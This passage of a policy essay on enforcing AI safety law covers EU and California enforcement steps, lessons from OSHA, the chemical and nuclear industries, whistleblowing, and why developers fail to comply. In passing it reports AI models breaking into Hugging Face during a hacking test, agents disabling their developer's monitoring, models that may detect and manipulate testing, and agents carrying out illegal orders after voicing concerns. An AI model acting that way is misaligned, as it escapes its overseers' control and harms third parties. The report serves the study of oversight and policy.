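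The FTC has a useful middle step that California lacks under SB 53. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can negotiate an order with the company, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks it. Such an order could turn a vague public assurance about safe testing into a specific duty. The order's reach depends on whether the FTC can show that the original practice was unfair or deceptive, which may be hard if the developer was careful about what it promised.

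### Which steps are missing?

The actions so far fit on the pyramid roughly as follows.

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Cooperative first year, August 2025 to August 2026 | Negotiations over OpenAI's reorganisation |
| Formal demand for information | Requests from 24 August 2026 | Subpoenas from California and the FTC |
| Warning | Spokesman's remarks on 11 September 2026 | Letter from 15 attorneys general, 3 August 2026 |
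| Binding promise | Available, none announced | California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI |
| Modest penalty | Fine for not answering a request, none announced | Up to $1 million under SB 53, none announced |
| Severe penalty or court order | Up to 3% of turnover, none announced | California's lawsuit, still pending |
| Removal from the market | Available, none announced | No such power in SB 53 |

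European law provides for nearly every step from persuasion to punishment, but Europe has not publicly gone beyond warnings. If a developer fails to answer a request from the AI Office, a fine may be the most useful next step. The AI Office could impose it without proving that a model was dangerous, and it would show other developers that the requests are serious.

California has the opposite problem. It went from subpoenas to a major lawsuit within a few months, and SB 53 gave it few options in between. The attorney general can write letters and negotiate, but has to go to court for even a small penalty under the law. He also can't order a developer to run a missing test by a set date. The state could add a power to issue such orders, with a daily penalty that grows until the company complies. As a more severe sanction, a judge might restrict what OpenAI does as part of the current case,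 but the state would have to win such restrictions again in court for each new developer.

Speed matters as much as the number of steps. A regulator that spent two months on each of six steps would need a year to get through them all, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. The AI Office and California could escalate faster by publishing in advance how long a company has to respond at each step. They could also publish which violations, such as hiding an incident or continuing a test after losing control of a model, would let them skip the lower steps.

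## Can publicity, customers, rivals and employees enforce rules?

People other than a state attorney general can make a company regret breaking a safety rule. Customers can buy elsewhere, other firms in the industry can put pressure on it, and its own staff can complain or leave. This could matter a great deal in AI, where no regulator has yet announced a fine under the new laws.

### One press release and 210 inspections

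In 2009 OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace $40,000 or more. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 fine, but only the larger fine led to a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the fine.

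After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had about 73% fewer violations, and fewer of their workers got hurt. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. At roughly $3,400 per inspection, that would have cost more than $700,000. But OSHA couldn't have replaced its inspections with press releases, because each release reported what an inspector had found.

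Johnson thinks employers complied mainly to keep workers from quitting or demanding higher pay after reading about dangers in their industry. If so, the effect depends on workers hearing the news and being able to act on it. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might make press releases less effective.

Publicity should reach AI researchers more easily than factory workers. Researchers follow news about their industry closely, and many could respond by taking a job at a rival. But most accusations against AI developers come from watchdogs and journalists, and a company can dismiss such accusations more easily than the official findings in OSHA press releases. California's attorney general could give an accusation more weight by publishing a finding under SB 53, even if the fine were small.

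### Do safety grades change what companies do?

The best-known ratings of AI developers come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

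The best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable AI, was a D+. Companies can publish another document much more easily than they can work out how to keep control of such AI.

Grades have improved only slightly since the ratings began. In 2024 Anthropic led with a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a DeepLearning.AI forum post. By December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top grade, a C+, according to a Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter. Anthropic's C+ was still the highest grade in July 2026. The editions covered different numbers of companies, so small differences in grades between editions don't mean much.

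Some evidence suggests that companies changed after being graded. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework. But five companies updated their frameworks around that time, and the Future of Life Institute itself connects this to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. Four of the five also weakened their promises to pause, and the fifth, xAI, fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic kept first place despite weakening its promise.

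The next edition could be a better test. The July index recommends specific changes that it says would take "relatively modest effort". For example, OpenAI could stop its leaders from overruling its internal safety group, and Google DeepMind could say who has the power to halt a release without the approval of its top executives. No law requires either change, so if the companies made them, the changes would be easier to attribute to the ratings.

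A good grade is also weak evidence that a company can do its safety work without an accident. The July index ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, largely because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. That same month, models in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face. The experts had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they couldn't have considered the break-in.

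Companies can also question the graders' neutrality, since one of the seven is the founder of Encode, which helped to bring about SB 53.

A newer rating grades models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It is meant to help users choose a model, so developers may have a commercial reason to care about it. But a model that refuses every harmful request from customers can still be dangerous while its developer is testing its hacking ability.

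### Do customers or insurers demand safety audits?

There is little public evidence that customers or insurers make frontier developers undergo safety audits, but business customers routinely ask software suppliers for proof that their data will be secure. Developers have also sought broader certificates to show to buyers. In January 2025 Anthropic obtained one under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such a certificate covers a company's management procedures, not the safety of its models.

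Customers have little reason to ask for safeguards against harm to other people. A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts will suffer if the model makes mistakes or leaks documents, but it loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon.

Large customers can give developers a reason to relax their own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models. The Future of Life Institute reports that they gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defence partnerships.

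Insurers have a better reason to care about harm to strangers, because they may have to pay for it. In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers sent engineers to inspect them. But many insurers seem to want to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk doesn't need to know how well a company controls it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

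A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers something closer to boiler insurance. It has written a standard for AI agents and combines insurance with audits against that standard. The insurance is mainly for businesses that sell products built on AI models, and it covers ordinary losses, such as those caused by an agent giving a customer false information. Catastrophes are much harder to insure because there are no past claims to base a price on and a single event could bankrupt the insurer.

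Congress could give insurers more reason to inspect developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Developers facing such claims would want insurance, and insurers would want to see their safeguards before covering them. For now, the strongest demand for audits comes from government. The paper also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

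### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Companies have a reason to police each other when one firm's accident harms them all. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of conduct on pollution, accidents and other risks.

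In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies over roughly the programme's first decade. They found no evidence that members reduced their pollution faster, and some evidence that they reduced it more slowly. At the time, the trade association that ran the programme didn't require outside checks or expel companies that ignored its codes. A company with a poor record could therefore join to improve its image without changing what it did.

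Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, and estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But their companion study found that membership made accidents about 69% less likely. This may be because explosions are expensive for the company, so members already wanted to prevent them and could use advice on how. Cutting routine pollution mostly benefited the neighbours. If AI is similar, developers will learn from each other how to stop thieves from stealing their models, but will be slower to adopt precautions that mainly protect other people.

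American nuclear operators built a much stricter system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees studied in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Its teams of experts regularly inspected and graded each plant, and chief executives learned each other's grades at private meetings. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

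The operators also needed a regulator, because they had little power over the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the government closed it. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

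Rees's evidence is historical and has no comparison group, because every American nuclear operator joined the institute. Plants did become safer and more reliable, but the regulator had also become stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer pressure.

### Which of them does the Frontier Model Forum resemble?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices and supports research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities.

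| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of members | None required | Regular visits by expert teams | None announced |
| Grades | None | Shared among chief executives | None announced |
| Cost of a bad record | Very little | Dearer insurance and pressure from peers | None announced |
| Regulator behind it | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Could close a plant | The EU can withdraw a model, but California cannot under SB 53 |

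The forum looks much more like early Responsible Care. It could still be useful, because that chemical industry programme seems to have reduced accidents, and a developer that hears about a new attack can defend itself sooner. But the forum has no visible way to deal with a member that ignores its advice.

AI developers have some of the shared interest that held the nuclear industry together. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers proposed stricter rules for the whole industry. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help each other without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector from a rival company could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. An inspection body with its own permanent staff would reduce this problem, though developers might still worry about where those staff would work next.

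Competition can also loosen the rules that developers set for themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that some of the weakened promises to pause now depend on what competitors do, so a careless rival can free more careful developers from their promises.

### What unions add to enforcement

American workers, unionised or not, have a legal right to ask OSHA for an inspection and to have a representative accompany the inspector. But David Weil found in *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) that unions made a large difference to how the law worked in manufacturing. Unionised workplaces were more likely to be inspected, and inspectors examined them more thoroughly. A union can tell workers about their rights, supply someone who knows what to show the inspector, and help protect workers from retaliation.

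Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) examines whether unions make workers safer, using data on American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. Unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as broken bones, and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. They also reported more injuries overall, probably because their miners felt safer reporting minor ones. Mines were not unionised at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Research on the 1970s and 1980s had found no such benefit.

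AI researchers can find another job more easily than most miners can, which gives them more bargaining power. But many of them own shares in their employer, so a scandal or a delayed product can cost them money. California's SB 53 also doesn't provide inspectors for them to call in. Most of them would have to report a problem alone, so they depend heavily on legal protection against retaliation.

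### Whom does California protect?

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that the law protects two kinds of report. Any employee can report a violation of the law, including SB 53. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger, even if their company has broken no rule. In both cases the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the report is true.

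| Report | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| An accountant tells the attorney general that the company skipped tests its framework promised | Yes |
| A safety researcher warns that a model could help someone kill thousands, though no rule forbids its release | Yes |
| The accountant gives the same warning | Probably not |
| A contractor who tests models makes either report | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
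| Any of them tells a journalist | No |

Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap, because developers often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists their removal among the late changes to the bill. The San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers narrowed the protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, although the governor's expert panel had recommended covering contractors. When the outlet asked who had requested the changes, the office of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said it was unable to answer.

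SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people, so an employee who thinks a model might kill 40 has no clear protection for saying so unless the company has also broken a law. Federal laws covering aviation, cars and railways protect workers and contractors who report any safety hazard. New York's general whistleblower law also covers contractors, and it applies even if only one person is in danger.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the compromise, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more people would use them unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit whom a whistleblower may tell, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because a report to the attorney general's office doesn't make a trade secret public, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public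 records requests.

The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about every ten minutes. A whistleblower can also sue, and the employer then has to show that it had a legitimate reason for its actions. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says such cases are likely to be slow and expensive, partly because the law is unclear about what an employee could recover.

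SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell the board about reports every quarter. This makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them about a problem.

Europe's protections are broader in some ways. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can anonymously report violations of the AI Act, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered these reports. The directive protects contractors, former employees, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. But most frontier developers employ many of their researchers in California, where European law may not help someone who loses their job.

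It is too early to tell whether people will use these channels. California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, starting in 2027.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Most of the warnings that reached the public in autumn 2026 came from people who had resigned. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He claimed that their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, not that it was fake.

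Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that this time senior people still at the company endorsed the warning.

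On 3 October David Robinson announced that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. SB 53 requires reports much like Robinson's, so his departure is a reason not to treat such reports as proof that a company is careful.

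The resignations got attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. It is harder to show that the resignations changed what companies did. OpenAI paused some training that autumn, but it was also under investigation over the Hugging Face break-in.

A regulator couldn't do much with these warnings either, because SB 53 doesn't prohibit racing towards superintelligence or having a bad culture. To bring a case, an attorney general needs something more specific, such as the date of a skipped test or the name of a manager who ignored an alert.

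More specific information from insiders has changed a developer's conduct. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a week OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements. Reporters had documents that OpenAI couldn't plausibly deny, and its employees had an obvious reason to be angry. Both facts fit Johnson's explanation for why publicity works.

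### Should safety-minded staff stay or leave?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged members of AI companies' safety teams to leave in an open letter on 8 October. In *Bengio* (2026), he argues that these teams aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns from his own experience that people tend to believe whatever lets them keep doing work they love. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire people from these teams. But he acknowledges real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

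Many safety researchers stay because they expect someone less careful to replace them, a view Joe Benton describes among his former colleagues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Staying achieves little, though, if the company can easily find an equally careful replacement. If it can't, staying is more valuable, but losing the researcher would also hurt the company more, so a threat to leave should influence it more.

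The economist Albert Hirschman identified a further problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and they would have complained most effectively. If every researcher who worries about weak tests resigns, nobody may be left to notice the next weak test. Only insiders can see many violations of SB 53, so only they can report them.

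Benton left Anthropic to join METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks on developers are possible. He can still use his expertise there, and he can speak more freely than he could at Anthropic. But METR can see only what developers agree to show it, so it also needs people inside those companies who will tell it where to look.

To enforce safety rules, it seems best for some employees to stay at AI companies and others to move to organisations that check those companies. Those who stay should have real influence over tests or releases and be willing to use it. A researcher whose objections never change anything would probably do more good at an evaluator or a regulator.

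Employees would have far more power if they acted together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. They were defending him against a board whose job was to keep the company's work safe. Employees have never made a public threat on that scale over a broken safety promise.

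## What stops a company that wants to comply?

Employees who stay at an AI company to improve its safety work may have their managers' full support and still be unable to bring the company into compliance with the law. The rule may be unclear, a launch three weeks away may leave too little time, or nobody may know how to run a test needed to comply.

In *Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen give regulators 14 questions about why people break a rule. Most concern motives, inspections and penalties, but one is whether people know the rule, and another is whether they have the money, expertise and management systems to follow it. They say differences of this kind explain much of why some firms comply better than others.

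### Farmers and pulp mills

In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) found that Danish farmers' knowledge of environmental rules played "a critical role" in how well they followed them. A fine can't deter a farmer from breaking a limit he doesn't know about. The study also found that a sense of duty and other people's opinions mattered as much as calculations of cost and risk.

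Formal inspections helped up to a point, perhaps because they made the requirements clear, but coercion by inspectors could backfire. In a later paper, *Information, interesser og miljøregulering* (2002), Winter and May found that information improved farmers' compliance, but less than one might expect, so guidance is only part of the remedy.

Frontier developers employ lawyers who read every new AI law, so they are more likely to be unsure what a rule means than unaware that it exists. The EU's threshold for reporting incidents, for example, is unclear. The AI Office could settle many such questions by publishing worked examples, whereas a larger fine would only raise the penalty for guessing wrong.

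Even firms that understand the law equally well can perform very differently. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton's *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003) compared 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia. All generally met their legal limits. The nine North American mills with comparable figures released, on average, 38% of the organic pollution their permits allowed. But some mills were much cleaner than others, and the law explained little of the difference, since mills varied as much within a state as between countries.

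The way managers ran a mill predicted its pollution better. Before analysing the pollution data, the researchers classified each mill by how actively its managers looked for environmental problems, how they responded to outsiders, and whether they had routines such as self-audits and staff training. Mills in the most committed group, the "true believers", released an average of about 1,300 kilograms of organic pollution a day, compared with about 3,600 for the "committed compliers", two levels lower. In the American spill records for 1998 and 1999, true believers had no chemical spills, while committed compliers averaged 3.5 a year.

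One manager said that environmental mistakes had cost his mill $2.8 million in a year, through lost production and clean-up rather than fines. The mill made these mistakes even though it already had a strong financial reason to avoid them.

Fourteen mills are too few to separate the effect of management from the effects of other factors. Mills whose parent companies had earned higher profits in the early 1990s tended to have better equipment and more ambitious managers later, so good management depended partly on money. Because all the mills obeyed the law, the study is only indirect evidence about why firms break it.

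### Too few people and too little time

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who try to make their companies' AI systems fair, private, explainable and safe. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than building and releasing AI.

The people who do this work say their teams are severely understaffed because managers assign engineers to product development first. They often have to fit their tests into a schedule and budget that a product team has already set, which allows only a superficial check. Senior managers frequently push back if the work would cost money or delay a launch. Few companies have review boards that could object, and those boards often lack clear authority.

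Many staff also lack the necessary training. In one of the studies, people testing a model for bias ran every fairness measure in their software without understanding what the measures meant, then chose some to argue that the model was fair. The results would have looked thorough to a regulator.

Deng and colleagues also report progress. Before 2023, fairness testing usually depended on a few enthusiasts, whereas more recent studies describe dedicated jobs and established procedures. Many of the studies suggest that companies prepare before a regulator can enforce anything. They write internal policies, create positions and set aside money because they expect a law, and staff use the coming law to persuade their superiors to pay for the work. Kagan and colleagues found the same at the pulp mills, which made many of their largest investments in pollution control in response to rules that were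 still pending.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and people who work on safety have an interest in saying that they need more resources. Few of the studies concern generative AI, and Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though the review is unflattering to the industry.

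Frontier developers have far more money than most of these companies, but they can run short of time too. In an October 2024 review of its safety policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

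A longer interval between tests can make the tests better, but it also lets a model change more between them. A regulator could instead keep the interval and require a minimum number of weeks for testing before each release. It could also require that someone outside the product team be able to stop a launch. Anthropic's policy already gives a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the job of approving relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, and a regulator could ask how often that officer has refused approval.

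A larger fine would probably help somewhat with weak organisation, which money can fix more easily than the other obstacles. But trained evaluators take time to find, and writing more documents is the quickest way to look prepared. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies in regulated fields such as finance and health care often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. This is another form of decoupling, and a larger fine could encourage it unless the regulator checks who does the tests and how much time they get.

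### Models that don't follow instructions

Anthropic's review of its first year also described a failure that more staff might not have prevented. In its policy, the company had promised a safety margin, or buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions".

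Such problems persist. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

Developers also can't guarantee how a model will behave once it is in use. The Aithos Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, tests whether AI agents obey European law when they handle email, customer records and phone calls for a simulated business. In one test, an executive tells the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. In another, a telecoms company tells it to collect details of a customer's lifestyle for advertisers while handling a routine plan change. The agent passes only if it refuses the illegal part.

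In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, Aithos (2026) gave agents written instructions that named the jurisdiction, told them to follow EU law, quoted the relevant articles and described examples of the violations they would face. The average rate of legal compliance rose only from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model got above 39%.

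In these tests the agent also has an order to do something illegal, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the results. The tests therefore measure how often an agent puts the law before a conflicting order, not how often it would break the law unprompted. The conflict is still realistic, since a company's legal department may tell an agent to obey the law while its marketing department asks for the lifestyle data. In an earlier round of tests, some agents noted concerns about a task and then did it anyway, according to TechRepublic's *AI Compliance Failures Put Australian Enterprises on Notice* (2026).

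The Aithos tests concern privacy and manipulation, not catastrophes, and the laws involved mostly bind the business that uses the agent. But a frontier developer's safety framework also depends partly on models following instructions. Boone reported that California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own account of agents that had been able to disable its monitoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company expects to show that its models won't carry out serious sabotage, but can't guarantee it, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

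If no method exists for meeting a rule, a larger fine won't help a developer comply. It might even discourage developers from looking for problems, since finding a fault they can't fix creates evidence against them. Research would help more, along with standards that specify which tests and controls are good enough for now. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

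Standards could also require protections that don't rely on the model's good behaviour. Aithos gave its agents only written instructions. A business could add software that blocks certain actions, or require a person to approve them. For example, an agent without access to the customer database can't copy it to an advertiser, whatever it has been told.

A developer that can't make a model safe can still decline to release it, and a large fine could give it a reason to do so. Lawmakers should therefore be clear about whether they are requiring developers to guarantee that their models are safe, which may be impossible, or to hold back models they can't make safe, which is possible but expensive.

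### Rivals that won't wait

Restraint costs a company more when its competitors don't exercise it too. A pulp mill in British Columbia invested $1 billion in new facilities and by the early 1990s was making paper without any chlorine. The paper was cream instead of bright white and cost more to make, so too few customers wanted it. The mill lost money and went back to using some chlorine, and managers at other mills took its experience as a warning.

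The industry did adopt other expensive equipment, such as better wastewater treatment systems. Kagan and colleagues think this was partly because regulation carried an implicit promise that every competitor would have to make the same investment.

Anthropic's safety policy reflects the same problem. In version 2.2 (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

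Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, lists what Anthropic will do about models that could replace its research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
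| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

The last situation may well be the most likely. Anthropic also doesn't have to delay unless it has "clear evidence" that it leads or "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful, and it admits in the policy that it will often lack enough information to tell. Since developers keep their unreleased models secret, these promises might rarely take effect.

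Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". That fairly describes Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, but other commitments don't depend on rivals. Anthropic still promises to publish regular reports on risk and to keep its existing protections against people with basic training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

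OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which it was still applying in February 2026, allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

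Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is plausible, although its policy says the situation "has not yet arisen". A pause by a leading company might also persuade governments to act, or show competitors' employees that stopping is possible. Anthropic gives these possibilities little weight, and it has a large commercial interest in not pausing.

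Rules that apply to every developer would make it cheaper to be careful. Suppose four weeks of testing costs a developer $50 million if its rival launches in the meantime, but only $5 million if the rival has to test as well. A company willing to spend $5 million on safety, but not $50 million, will test only under a rule that binds both. Raising the fine for that company alone might force it to test, but it would then lose business to a rival that doesn't.

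Companies are still tempted to cheat under a common rule, because one that skips its tests while its rival waits gains four weeks. The regulator has to check both companies, and each has to believe that the regulator is checking the other. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers, and that countries harmonise their standards.

No government can impose such a rule on the whole world. But Kagan and colleagues found that when one jurisdiction tightened its requirements for pulp mills, others commonly followed.

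### Can't or won't?

A company can also claim that it is unable to comply when it is only unwilling to pay. Gallagher recalls a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors behind billion-dollar training runs wouldn't tolerate promises that cut into returns. If they are right, even a manager who sincerely wants to comply will face pressure to call an expensive safeguard impossible.

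Parker and Nielsen point out that more money and expertise make it easier for a firm to follow a rule, but also to get around it or fight the regulator. A frontier developer with hundreds of engineers has less excuse than a start-up for missing a deadline, but is more likely to make its excuse sound convincing.

A regulator can ask for evidence that is hard to produce after the fact.

| What the company says | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
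|---|---|---|
| The rule was unclear | It asked the regulator before the release | It wrote the rule itself and noticed the problem only when the rule became costly |
| There wasn't enough time or staff | It began hiring when the law passed | Managers refused the safety team's requests or fixed the launch date first |
| Nobody knows how to do it | Competitors and independent researchers fail too | A competitor does much better with known methods |
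| Competitors would have overtaken it | It supported a rule that would bind everyone | It lobbied against that rule |

Comparisons between companies may be the most useful evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's account of their own motives. Aithos also checked how often models did things that their own makers' usage policies forbid. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 2% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 79%. The exact figures are uncertain, because AI models judged the runs and the policies are often vague. Most of the policies are also rules for customers, not promises about the model. But a gap this large suggests that much of the bad behaviour was avoidable. Comparisons can't show what was avoidable if every developer neglects the same problem, so a regulator also needs independent researchers who can say what is possible.

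When the evidence is unclear, the regulator could give the company the time it asks for and restrict the model until the work is done. A manager whose company ran pulp mills in both Canada and the United States told Kagan and colleagues that Canadian regulators would agree on a schedule for meeting a standard, while American regulators wanted "compliance today". Overall, the Canadian mills were no dirtier than the American ones.

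Suppose a developer says it has no reliable test for whether its agents can escape human control. The regulator could give it six months to develop one and, until then, require a person's approval before the agents access the internet. A company that already knows how to run the test would probably run it rather than lose six months of business. The restriction would be hard on an honest developer that has no test, but it would keep the public from bearing the risk while the developer works on one.
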